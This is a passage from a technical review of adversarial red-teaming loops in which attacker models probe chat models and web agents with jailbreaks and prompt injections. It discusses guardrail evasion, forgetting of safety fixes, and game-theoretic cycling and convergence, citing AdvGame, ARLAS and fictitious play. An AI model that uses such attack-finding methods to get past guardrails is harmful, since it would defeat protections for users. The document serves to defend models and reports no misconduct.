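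*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) provides better evidence on the amount, although it tests mathematical reasoning, not safety. Sheikh trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter model on 579 worked solutions, about eight times each, and another on 4,480 solutions, once each. Both copies then solved about 95% of the test problems. After further training on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics, the copy trained on repeated solutions fell to 86.0%, while the other copy's score did not fall.

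Sheikh then tested replay by replacing 6.25% of each later batch, or two examples in 32, with solutions from the original training. In a fairly gentle stage of further training without replay, the copy with repeated solutions had lost 13.1 points more than the other copy. With replay, the gap was 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In a harsher stage, with three times the learning rate, accuracy was 91.5% with replay and 59.3% without it. Replay helped less when the new training rewarded bare answers without reasoning, where accuracy ended at 55.8% with replay and 22.5% without it. A small amount of replay can therefore protect a skill well against unrelated training, but less well against training that rewards the opposite behavior. New safety fixes could resemble either case.

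The lost skill also came back quickly. After the harsher stage on everyday instructions, five updates of reasoning training closed 98% of the gap, so the later training had suppressed the skill without erasing it. If safety defences behave the same way, repairing a forgotten one would take little training, as long as someone notices the loss.

How the model first learned a skill also affected how much it forgot. A third copy saw the same 579 problems as often as the first, but with a new correct solution each time, and it lost nothing in these stages. For an agent, this suggests replaying old scenarios with fresh responses instead of repeating the same demonstrations. The advantage may not extend to new abilities. When Sheikh taught the model an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic, the copy trained on fresh solutions lost the most in the gentler stage.

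### Keeping fixes outside the weights

Developers can avoid this kind of forgetting by leaving the weights unchanged. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores each fix as a written rule in a guardrail that screens requests to a chat model. In every round, an attacking system looks for prompts that get past the guardrail. A language model then uses the successful prompts to write more general rules, which are added to the existing list. The researchers then test the guardrail on harmless prompts, three for each harmful one, to check that it does not block too many of them.

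Adding a rule leaves the text of earlier rules intact, whereas a weight update can alter everything the model has learned. Forgetting is still possible, because another language model applies the whole list and may overlook a rule or find that two conflict. Huang and colleagues tested for this by running the attacks from each of the four rounds against later guardrails. Newer guardrails did better on every set, including the oldest, and false alarms remained rare.

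The test somewhat overstates the guardrail's improvement because it uses only attacks that had already succeeded once. Some of those attacks probably succeeded by luck and would have failed on a second try even with the old rules. This bias affects the measured improvement more than the comparison among later guardrails.

The same method can store fixes in program code. In a second experiment, one AI agent attacked a pharmacy management program that had ten known vulnerabilities, and another rewrote the code to remove them. By the fifth round, the second agent had fixed 90% of the vulnerabilities, and the program still worked. Storing fixes in code also lets developers rerun the same attacks after every change and reject any patch that brings back an old vulnerability.

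Rules were less effective at stopping new attacks on the chat model. The guardrail's success rate against the latest attacks rose from 0% to only 45% over the four rounds, though the attacker needed an average of 11 attempts per success instead of 1.5.

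## Moving targets and cycles

A defence can also stop working because the generator has changed, even if the agent has forgotten nothing. The opponent is part of each learner's environment, so the environment changes whenever the opponent's weights do, which makes it nonstationary. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, point out that each set of fixed opponents gives the learner a different single-agent problem. The convergence guarantees of most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the problem staying the same.

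Old rollouts become misleading in a nonstationary environment. A batch that the agent collected against an earlier version of the generator contains the attacks that version used most, and perhaps none of the attacks the current version uses.

Estimates of future reward also go out of date. PPO, the method behind *CoER*, compares each result with such an estimate. Suppose its prediction network predicts a reward of 0.8 in some kind of scenario, and the generator then improves until the agent averages 0.4. A rollout that earns 0.6 is now better than average, but its advantage is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so updates make such rollouts less likely until the prediction adjusts. GRPO avoids this error because it compares each rollout with a fresh group sampled against the current opponent.

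Even a learner with perfect data and predictions would have to keep changing, because the best policy depends on what the opponent does. The method is partly meant to force this change. In *MAGIC*, a loop for chat models, the generator keeps finding new ways to rewrite harmful requests while the defending model learns to recognize and refuse them. But the two models can keep changing without either one getting better.

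### Deciding when each side learns

Developers can keep the target fixed by freezing one model while the other trains, but they have to choose how long to freeze it. A longer freeze gives the learner more time to adapt before the target changes, but it may also cause the learner to overfit to the frozen opponent.

Bullwinkel and colleagues usually switched sides every 10 steps, but found little difference when they switched after every step. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the attack success rate against the defending model over three seeds.

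| Test set | Switching every 10 steps | Switching every step |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 6.0% ± 1.8 |
| WildJailbreak | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 6.6 |
| DAN | 22.9% ± 5.8 | 28.2% ± 5.9 |
| WildGuardTest | 1.9% ± 0.6 | 1.9% ± 0.5 |

Every difference is within one standard deviation. The experiment also stopped at 300 steps, while in a longer reported run the two models' rewards fluctuated until about step 500. The interval might have a larger or smaller effect once training has settled.

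The two sides can also learn at different speeds if they have different learning rates or numbers of updates. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, for example, Tava gave the generator two updates for each update of the defending model. If the generator learns much faster than the agent, the generator is always close to its best response, so the agent in effect trains against its own worst case. This takes a lot of computation, as the adversary's training did in the nine-round Go experiment.

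Leader-follower training, which economists model as a Stackelberg game, applies the same idea more directly. The leader commits to a strategy knowing that the follower will play the best response to it. In the invented game with two attacks, an agent that leads would choose policy c, because the generator can reach at most 20% against it, compared with 60% against policy a or b. With large models, the follower's response is hard to predict. Exact methods have to calculate how a small change in the agent would alter the fully trained generator, so a common substitute is to update the generator faster than the agent.

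### Staying close to a reference model

Developers can also slow the target down by penalizing a model for moving far from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before the loop began. If the model π gives response y to input x, the penalized reward is

R(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are.

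The penalty keeps each model's opponent close to a known reference model. It also discourages the generator from producing unreadable text. But if the agent's reference model is its version from before safety training, a strong penalty also keeps the agent close to the behaviour the developers want to change.

### How AdvGame trains both models

AdvGame, introduced in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), combines this penalty with preference updates and a moving average. It was built for chat models that use no tools, and it updates both models at every step instead of alternating between them.

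Each step starts from a harmful or harmless request. The generator rewrites the request in two ways, and the defending model answers each version twice. A judge model compares the two answers to each version and picks the better one. For a harmful request, that is the better deflection, meaning a safe reply on a related subject. For a harmless request, it is the more helpful answer. The judge then compares the two rewritten requests, using the preferred answer to each, and both models learn from their own pairs. If w is the winning response in a pair and l the losing one, the loss to be minimized is

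−log σ( β log [π(w) / π_ref(w)] − β log [π(l) / π_ref(l)] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the winner becomes more likely relative to the loser, with both measured against the reference model. Paulus and colleagues set β to 0.1.

The generator wins on a harmful request when the defending model complies, and on a harmless request when it deflects. This goal is not simply the reverse of the defending model's, because then the generator could win by making the defending model produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer.

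Each model generates the text for these comparisons using a moving average of its weights over recent steps, not its latest weights. The attacks that the defending model receives therefore change more gradually than the generator does. Preference updates can use text from a slightly different model, whereas GRPO works best on a model's own recent output.

The researchers also removed or replaced parts of the method. The table gives attack success rates for a 7-billion-parameter defending model.

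| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Generator learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Latest weights instead of a moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| GRPO instead of preference updates | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

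Removing the moving average did more harm than leaving the generator untrained. Paulus and colleagues suggest that training on text from the latest weights may overfit a model to recent changes. Their test doesn't show which average matters more, because it changes both the attacks the defending model sees and the answers that model learns from.

The GRPO version had unstable reward curves, and the defending model's performance declined during training. GRPO itself may not be the cause, because this version also used separate scores instead of comparisons and learned from the models' latest output. In the preference version, either of those changes alone raised the HarmBench rate to roughly the GRPO level or higher. Paulus and colleagues say that better settings and rewards might improve GRPO.

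Bullwinkel and colleagues later found GRPO stable in all their joint training runs, including when they switched sides at every step, combined the rewards before normalizing them, or started with an untrained generator. None of the opposite choices (switching less often, normalizing the rewards before combining them, or starting with a trained generator) can therefore be essential to stability on its own. Bullwinkel's team judged stability by the defending model's helpfulness, which stayed high throughout, while Paulus's team looked at swings in both models' rewards. Helpfulness could stay high even while the two models kept reacting to each other without settling.

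### A cycle in the small example

A loop can fail to make overall progress even when each side learns exactly what it should. In the game with two attacks, suppose each model trains against a frozen opponent until it reaches its best response.

| Step | Agent | Generator | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent trains against A | a | A | 10% |
| The generator trains against a | a | B | 60% |
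| The agent trains against B | b | B | 10% |
| The generator trains against b | b | A | 60% |
| The agent trains against A | a | A | 10% |

After four changes, both models are back where they started. The agent never finds policy c, because c is not the best response to either attack alone, even though it is the agent's equilibrium strategy. No attack succeeds more than 20% of the time against c, and the agent cannot do better than c when the generator uses A in 20% to 80% of its scenarios.

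Throughout the cycle, the agent's exploitability is 40 percentage points, the gap between 60% and 20%, and more rounds would not reduce it. The developers would repeatedly see the agent learn to beat the generator and could easily mistake this for progress.

An agent that learned slowly against a fast generator would escape the cycle. Suppose the agent starts with policy a and moves toward better policies in small steps, while the generator always switches to the stronger attack. At first the generator uses B, so the agent shifts mainly toward b. Once the agent uses a and b about equally often, the generator alternates between A and B. Over each pair of switches, a and b allow 35% on average and c allows 20%, so the agent uses c more and more until c replaces both. The agent has to try c occasionally, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen a policy that the agent never samples.

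### The smooth version

Cycles can also occur when both sides learn gradually. In the example without policy c, let x be the agent's probability of using b minus 0.5, and let y be the generator's probability of using A minus 0.5. The attack success rate is then 35% plus 100xy percentage points. If the agent always uses b and the generator always uses A, x and y are both 0.5 and the rate is 60%, as in the original table.

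Without the constants, this is the game f(x, y) = xy, where the agent changes x to lower f and the generator changes y to raise it. The equilibrium is at x = 0 and y = 0. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) uses this game to explain why image generators trained against a critic network often oscillate. The paper lets x and y take any value, which simplifies the mathematics.

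If both sides take a gradient step of size η at the same time, then

x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx.

Squaring and adding these gives

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

With steps of size 0.1, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of 1.01 with each step. The pair circles the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, and its distance grows by about 37% per circuit. After 140 steps the distance has doubled. Smaller steps slow the spiral but never reverse it, because the growth factor, 1 + η² for step size η, is always greater than 1.

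Taking turns prevents the spiral. If the generator responds to the agent's new position, so that y′ = y + ηx′, the quantity x² + y² − ηxy stays constant. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with steps of 0.1, the squared distance from the origin stays within about 5% of its original value, so the two sides circle the origin forever without converging to it. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) proved in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* that alternating gradient steps stay bounded and cycle in games of this kind.

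Looking ahead does bring the two sides together. In the method called extrapolation, each side works out where both would be after an ordinary step and calculates the gradient there. It then goes back and takes its real step from the original position using that gradient. The squared distance changes by a factor of 1 − η² + η⁴, or 0.9901 with steps of 0.1, so the distance halves in about 140 steps. Optimistic updates achieve a similar effect more cheaply by assuming that the gradient will keep changing as it just did. If gₜ is the current gradient and gₜ₋₁ the previous one, the learner follows

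2gₜ − gₜ₋₁.

In an adversarial loop, this amounts to training the agent partly for where the generator seems to be heading.

A penalty for moving away from a reference point also damps the cycle, but where the pair settles depends on the reference. Suppose each side has a penalty of strength 0.1 on its squared distance from a fixed reference. If the reference is the equilibrium, the squared distance to it shrinks by the same factor of 0.9901. If the reference is x = 1 and y = 0, the pair settles just as quickly, but at a point about 0.1 away from the equilibrium. A weaker penalty would bring that point closer to the equilibrium but take longer to stop the circling.

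| Update with steps of 0.1 | Effect on squared distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Grows by a factor of 1.01 per step | Spirals outward |
| Alternating | Stays within about 5% of its starting value | Circles |
| Extrapolation | Shrinks by a factor of 0.9901 per step | Reaches the equilibrium |
| Simultaneous, with a penalty toward a fixed reference | Shrinks at the same rate around a nearby point | Settles near the equilibrium |

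### Moving the reference

A moving reference can remove this error. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) compares a fixed reference, one periodically reset to the current policy, and a running average of past policies. Both moving references can catch up with the policy as it settles, so they no longer pull it away from the equilibrium.

A moving reference can also fall too far behind the policy. The penalty then pulls the policy toward outdated behaviour more strongly than the game pulls it forward, and in Savcı's experiments the policy sometimes collapsed into one that was easy to exploit. A reference that resets every 200 updates is about 100 updates old on average, but its age reaches 200 just before a reset. A running average with the same mean age has no such peaks. In neural network training, the policy collapsed in 10 of 40 runs with the resetting reference and in none of 40 with the running average.

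Resetting more often should remove most of that difference. Across all the settings Savcı tried, the two methods collapsed about equally often. The running average helped only in games where ordinary self-play goes in cycles. The tests used small matrix games and games such as Connect Four and Othello, so they do not show which method is best for language models. AdvGame also uses its moving average differently, to generate the training text, while its penalty uses a separate reference model.

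### What the theory guarantees

The circling in f(x, y) = xy is typical of a large class of games. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied learners that follow whatever has worked best so far, with a smoothing term that keeps them from switching abruptly. In a two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use all their strategies, almost every continuous-time path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds for every standard smoothing term. Unlike a penalty toward a reference model, these terms do not stop the rotation.

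The average of the policies along such a path does approach the equilibrium. This happens because the game is zero-sum and each player has low regret, meaning that no single fixed strategy would have done much better over the whole history. A learner can therefore have low regret even if its current policy is always easy to exploit.

Alternating the updates also makes the average converge faster. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* that the average's error shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T alternating updates, again if some equilibrium uses every strategy. The known rate for simultaneous updates is 1/√T, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 100 times as many simultaneous updates, compared with about 10 times as many alternating ones.

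But developers deploy the last model, not the average. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026), a study of self-play training for language models, acknowledges that its convergence proof covers the average over training, while practitioners evaluate the final model. Averaging the weights of neural networks is not the same as averaging their behaviour, so a developer can't easily build the model that the theorem describes. A mixture of saved checkpoints, which fictitious play uses, comes closer.

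Other results cover the last model directly. In *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems*, Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues (2018) proved that ordinary gradient-type updates drift away from the equilibrium in games such as f(x, y) = xy, while updates that look ahead get closer at every step. Their convergence proof for such games requires exact gradients. Gradients are unavoidably noisy when a language model learns from a sample of rollouts, and with noisy gradients they proved convergence only under a stricter condition that these games don't meet.

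Strong enough penalties on both sides also make gradient updates converge instead of circling. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024) proved in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* that taking turns is faster than updating simultaneously in that case. They also found that neither schedule converges on games like f(x, y) = xy, but a version of alternation with a look-ahead step does.

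More recent work has proved faster last-iterate convergence. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) turns some methods whose average policy converges into methods whose last policy converges. In two-player zero-sum games, the resulting error shrinks in proportion to log d / T, where d is the number of strategies and T is the number of rounds. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that last-iterate methods also exist for a two-player game in which language models compete to write the response people prefer, but that no general last-iterate guarantee exists for the versions it studies with more players.

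All these theorems treat a strategy as a list of probabilities that the learner can adjust directly. A language model has billions of weights, and changing them to improve one response also changes others. The theorems show why a loop might cycle and which remedies are worth trying, but they do not guarantee that a particular loop will converge.

### Skill and rock-paper-scissors

Most real contests mix skill with a rock-paper-scissors element. In a purely transitive game, players have a fixed order of strength, and a stronger player does at least as well as a weaker one against every opponent. Hernandez and colleagues explain that in a purely cyclic game, any improvement against one opponent comes with a loss against others. David Balduzzi and colleagues showed in 2019 how to split a symmetric zero-sum game into transitive and cyclic parts.

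Suppose developers save three versions of a game-playing program. Version 2 beats version 1 in 80% of games, version 3 beats version 2 in 80%, and versions 1 and 3 win equally often against each other. Each version's skill rating is its average result against all three versions, in percentage points above or below 50%, counting its result against itself as zero. The ratings are −10 for version 1, 0 for version 2 and +10 for version 3. They predict that version 2 should beat version 1 by 10 points, version 3 should beat version 2 by 10, and version 3 should beat version 1 by 20. Subtracting these predictions from the actual results leaves a cycle in which 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 3, each by 20 points. The program has improved, but version 3's 30-point margin over version 2 is three times the 10-point difference in their ratings, so that match overstates the improvement.

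In 2020 Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues compared the shape of real games, from tic-tac-toe to StarCraft II, to a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents the number of strategies at that level that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest at middling skill and narrow near perfect play, so cycles should be the biggest obstacle partway through training. Whether contests between generators and agents have this shape is unknown.

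Generators and agents also have different roles, so Balduzzi's calculation does not directly apply, but a similar test can be used. If attack success depended only on the generator's strength plus the agent's general weakness, the same agent would be best against every generator and no cycle could start. A cycle needs a trade-off, such as the one between policies a and b.

Language models may often be able to avoid this trade-off. In their analysis of AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues consider an ideal model that can choose its answer to each prompt independently, so that one policy is best whatever prompts the generator writes. A real model might likewise learn to resist hidden instructions in documents without losing its resistance to false authority in emails. Other conflicts are harder to remove. If an agent starts refusing harmless requests that look suspicious, training will make it more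 permissive, which may let disguised harmful requests through again.

### A self-play comparison from 2020

Hernandez and colleagues looked for cycles in practice by training small neural networks on repeated rock-paper-scissors. Each match had ten rounds, and the players had a memory of the previous three. The researchers saved 100 checkpoints during each training run and played every checkpoint against every other.

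When the network trained only against its latest version, it beat its most recent predecessors but alternately won and lost against older ones. Training against the more recent half of its history helped against those opponents, but the network lost to versions just outside that range. When it drew opponents equally from its whole history, most checkpoints beat earlier versions and lost to later ones, which is close to steady progress. A sampling rule that gave more weight to recent opponents brought the cycles back. Policy-space response oracles, a method that chooses mixtures of past opponents by solving a game among them, gave intermediate results. Its checkpoints after the 37th lost to those numbered 20 to 26.

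Each result comes from a single run, though the researchers say it was typical of many others. They estimated each win rate from only 30 matches, so the standard error for an even contest is about nine percentage points. The broad patterns are more reliable than individual comparisons. The researchers chose this game because it is highly cyclic, so the results do not show how often cycles occur elsewhere.

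### Telling a cycle from progress

An attack success rate that rises and falls during training can reflect either a cycle or steady progress. In the controlled run of GPT-Red's training method described earlier, Wallace and colleagues found that the generator's success rate against one agent dipped whenever the agent learned to resist the generator's current strategy, until the generator found a new one. In the small example, the success rate would also dip each time the agent learned a or b, but the generator would then return to an old attack.

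Other measurements from these runs suggest progress. The agent's average resistance to direct prompt injections outside its training rose almost steadily, whereas in a pure cycle it should have gone up and down or stayed flat. It ended higher than that of agents trained against frozen generators, whether or not those generators could test drafts on the agent. The cross-play results described earlier also show that the generator improved, but they provide little evidence about whether the agent kept its old defences.

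This evidence is limited because an average over many tests can rise while defences against a few attacks are repeatedly gained and lost. The controlled runs also used tasks in which one general rule, to obey the higher-ranking instruction, is enough to resist every attack. Tool-using agents face more trade-offs because they often have to act on information from emails and web pages.

Developers could test for a cycle more directly by labelling the generator's strategies throughout training and checking whether old ones return and work again. They could also freeze a copy of the agent at regular intervals and train a new generator against each copy. In the small example, each new generator would reach 60%, which would show that the agent was no harder to exploit than before. If the agent were really improving, later generators should have lower success rates or need more training to reach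 the same rate.

A temporary reversal in a metric isn't enough to show that the generator is cycling. In one of Tava's runs, the share of the generator's original diversity that remained fell to 0.66 at update 16, rose to 0.83 at update 18 and then fell again. This share measures how varied the attacks were, so it can't show whether the generator had gone back to old ones. Its confidence intervals were also 0.15 to 0.19 wide on average, so some of the change may be noise.

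There is very little direct evidence of cycling in language-model loops. Neither Tava nor the published work on GPT-Red, AdvGame and *AgentSafeEvo* reports a complete cycle, in which both models return to earlier strategies and old results repeat. In *FORK*, a newer guardrail probably did worse against an older attacker, but that is one step backward, not a cycle. The best evidence about a tool-using agent is the cross-play table for *AgentSafeEvo*, where later agents did better against every saved generator.

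The lack of reported cycles is weak evidence that they don't happen, because few teams have looked for them and many runs are short. In the game f(x, y) = xy, one cycle takes about 63 steps of size 0.1 but about 630 of size 0.01. A training loop that changes its models slowly could therefore end partway through its first cycle, and its curves would look like steady improvement.

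## Fictitious play and training against past opponents

The cycle in the small example depends on each model training only against its current opponent. The agent stops defending against attack A because the generator now uses only B. If the agent trained against every attack the generator had used so far, A would stay in the mixture. Fictitious play, one of the earliest methods for finding an equilibrium, uses the opponent's whole history in this way.

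### Brown's procedure

George Brown of the RAND Corporation described the method in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (1949) and published it more fully in 1951. In every round, each player chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past choices. If xₜ is a player's average after t rounds and b is the next choice, the new average is

xₜ₊₁ = (t xₜ + b) / (t + 1).

Each choice therefore moves the average less than the one before it. In Brown's version the players took turns, but Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that they choose simultaneously in nearly all later work.

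In the small example, policy a allows 10% of type A attacks and 60% of type B attacks to succeed. Policy b allows 60% of type A and 10% of type B, and policy c allows 20% of each. The table shows simultaneous fictitious play starting from A and a. When two choices are equally good, a player keeps its previous one.

| Round | Generator's past attacks | Agent chooses | Agent's past policies | Generator chooses |
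|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | a | none | A |
| 2 | A once | a | a once | B |
| 3 | A once, B once | c | a twice | B |
| 4 | A once, B twice | c | a twice, c once | B |
| 5 | A once, B three times | c | a twice, c twice | B |
| 6 | A once, B four times | c | a twice, c three times | B |
| 7 | A once, B five times | b | a twice, c four times | B |

In round 3 the agent finds policy c, which it never found in the cycle, because c is the best response to an even mixture of A and B. The generator keeps using B because the average still includes the agent's early rounds with a. By round 7, five of the six past attacks are B, so b allows only 18% against the history and becomes the best response.

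The agent returns to c in round 12, stays with it for 30 rounds, and then spends six rounds on a. These detours continue indefinitely, with longer and longer gaps between them. The next table compares the agent's latest policy with its average policy, which picks one of the agent's past policies at random for each rollout. The percentages are the success rates of the better attack.

| After round | Latest policy | Against the latest policy | Against the average |
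|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a | 60% | 60% |
| 6 | c | 20% | 33% |
| 7 | b | 60% | 30% |
| 11 | b | 60% | 36% |
| 41 | c | 20% | 24% |
| 47 | a | 60% | 26% |
| 187 | b | 60% | 21% |

The average approaches the equilibrium value of 20%, though unevenly. The latest policy shows no such trend. A developer who kept only the newest model would get an ideal agent after round 186 and one that fails 60% of the time against the right attack after round 187.

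That developer does well in this example because the newest policy is c in 173 of the first 186 rounds. Rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, has no safe single move. In fictitious play, the players choose rock once, then paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on. After 900 rounds, each has played rock 280 times, paper 300 and scissors 320, a mixture with an exploitability of 0.02. But the latest move is scissors, which loses every round to rock.

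### What Robinson proved

*An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (Robinson, 1951) proved that this convergence happens in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. The best result an opponent can get against a player's average strategy approaches the equilibrium value, whatever the starting choices. Robinson's proof covers both simultaneous and alternating play, and she noted that alternating play seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

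The proof is by induction on the size of the payoff table. If some strategy is never a best response during a long stretch of play, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, for which the theorem already holds, so the error can grow only slowly. If every strategy is a best response at some point in the stretch, all the accumulated scores must be close together. The error is then bounded by a fixed amount, which becomes negligible when divided by the number of rounds.

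The averages do not have to settle on a single mixture. In the small example, A makes up 80% of the generator's history through round 41 and 20% through round 186. Both mixtures are equilibrium strategies for the generator, and its average keeps moving back and forth between them.

The theorem can fail outside zero-sum games. Berger notes that Lloyd Shapley constructed a game with three strategies per player in which the averages never converge. Many training loops for agents use rewards that are only approximately zero-sum, so the theorem may not hold for them.

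### How fast the averages converge

Researchers usually measure the error by the duality gap, which is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. Robinson's argument implies that the gap shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)), where t is the number of rounds and the players have m and n strategies. With ten strategies each, this bound falls to a tenth of its value only after 10¹⁸ times as many rounds.

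In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a much faster rate of t^(−1/2) for every game, at which the same improvement would take only 100 times as many rounds. Daskalakis and Pan found a counterexample in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), but it depends on an adversary choosing among a player's equally good strategies. In *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019), Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono argued that the conjecture probably held under a fixed rule for ties, and proved it for a class of games that includes the counterexample.

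The conjecture is false even without ties. In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, Yuanhao Wang (2025) constructed a game with ten strategies per player in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3) and no ties occur after the first move. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and play in one copy cancels progress in the others.

In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono went further in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, with a computer-checked proof. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 strategies per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), again without ties after the first move. With 76 strategies per player, the rate is t^(−1/8), so cutting the gap to a tenth eventually takes 100 million times as many rounds. It is still unknown how slow the worst game of a given size can be under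 a fixed tie-breaking rule, or what features of a game guarantee Karlin's rate.

The slowness comes from updating in discrete steps. If players adjusted their averages continuously, the gap would shrink in proportion to 1/T, where T is the elapsed time. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) credits this result to Harris (1998).

These games were designed to make fictitious play converge slowly, and nobody knows whether contests between generators and agents resemble them. But a loop for language models may run for only 10 or 20 rounds, each requiring a lot of training. Robinson's theorem is a good reason to keep old opponents in the mixture, but it is little help in predicting how robust an agent will be after 20 rounds.

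### Approximating the average with a network

In a game with long sequences of moves, a player's best response and the average of its past best responses are both hard to compute. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) introduced neural fictitious self-play, which gives each player two neural networks. One learns an approximate best response by reinforcement learning. The other approximates the average by learning to imitate the player's past best responses.

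When policies make many decisions, averaging them at any one decision requires weighting each policy's action probabilities by how often it reaches that decision. Suppose one saved agent opens a malicious email in 90% of rollouts and never obeys it, while another opens it in 10% and always obeys. If a developer samples the two agents equally often, 90% of the rollouts in which the email is opened come from the first agent. The average policy should therefore obey in 10% of those rollouts, not the 50% given by a plain average of the two agents' probabilities. An imitation network trained on actions recorded in complete rollouts learns this weighting automatically, because the first agent supplies most of the examples with an open email.

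Each player in Heinrich and Silver's method has two networks, which learn from separate memories. The best-response network learns from recent play. The imitation network learns the player's average policy from a reservoir, a random sample of its best-response actions so far in which early actions are as likely to remain as late ones. During training, the player follows its average policy 90% of the time and its best response 10% of the time. Without that 10%, it would record no best responses to imitate.

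Heinrich and Silver tested the method on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards. The method's exploitability fell to 0.06, a level that exact calculation typically reaches after about 1,000 iterations. The method diverged when they replaced the reservoir with a window of recent actions. They also trained players with deep Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and no averaging in their behaviour. These players remained highly exploitable, and even the average of their past behaviour did not approach an equilibrium. Heinrich and Silver attribute this to the training data, which covered a narrow range of situations and changed abruptly with the players' policies.

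In limit Texas hold'em, a full-sized poker game, the method lost to the three best programs of a 2014 competition by between 14 and 52 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths, so the method came fairly close to programs that relied on expert knowledge of poker.

Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses. A generalised version of fictitious play from 2006 allows for this and still guarantees convergence if the errors shrink to zero. *DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) relies on this version for simulated racing and pursuit games. It trains a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, to find the best responses. Nobody can verify that the errors shrink for a large language model.

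### ARLAS and its pool of generators

Google's ARLAS applies part of this idea to web agents. At the start of each rollout in iteration i, the training software picks a generator uniformly at random from the i saved so far, and the agent trains against it. The generator trains only against the latest agent.

Wang and colleagues, who developed ARLAS, use the pool to prevent a cycle in which the agent learns to resist one pattern of attack while forgetting how to resist another. They don't train the generator against old agents, so that it looks for new attacks on the strongest agent instead of repeating ones that work only on outdated versions. Unlike a stored failure, a saved generator can write a new attack for any page. Saved models also take little storage space, because ARLAS trains a small set of added weights for each model and leaves the original weights unchanged.

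The agent's side of this arrangement resembles fictitious play, since a uniform draw from past generators is their average. The rest differs in several ways:

- In fictitious play, the generator would also train against the average of past agents. *CoER*, which trains both models against past opponents, is closer to the original in this respect.
- Each iteration improves the agent somewhat but does not train it all the way to a best response.
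- ARLAS returns the final agent, while Robinson's theorem is about the average.
- The game is not strictly zero-sum, although Wang and colleagues describe it that way. If the agent fails its task without leaking anything, both models get −1.

The theorem therefore does not apply to ARLAS, but the departures are not necessarily harmful. In the small example, a generator that responds only to the latest agent switches to A one round after the agent first chooses b, while a generator in ordinary fictitious play takes three rounds. The agent therefore returns to c after two rounds on b, rather than the five it spends there in ordinary fictitious play.

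Combining the pool with GRPO can add noise to the advantages. ARLAS runs a group of 16 rollouts per task and, as published, draws a generator separately for each rollout. A rollout can then get a high advantage because it faced a weak early generator, even if the agent did not act unusually well. Using the same generator for the whole group would remove this noise, but the agent would then face only one opponent per task in each iteration.

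### Whether the pool helped

To test the pool's effect, Wang and colleagues also trained an agent against only the latest generator. They used the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and three random seeds. On web tasks held out from training, the agent trained with the pool leaked information less often than the one trained without it. This held for attacks from each method's generator. The agent trained without the pool still improved on the original model, by about as much as an agent trained against a generator with frozen weights.

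On AgentDojo, a benchmark with different tasks and attacks, the attack success rate was 5.4% with the pool and 6.6% without it. The original model's rate was 6.3%, so training without the pool gave no benefit there. SPAG, a method adapted from a language game, also reached 5.4% with a different training objective and no pool, so a pool is evidently not the only way to get that result. The differences are about one percentage point.

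These tests are evidence that the pool improves the final agent, but not that it does so by preventing cycles. Wang and colleagues made cross-play tables only for the version with the pool. With Gemma, later agents resisted each saved generator better than earlier agents did. With Qwen3, a 14-billion-parameter model that leaked little to begin with, progress was less steady. A matching table for the version without the pool would show whether old attacks had started working again.

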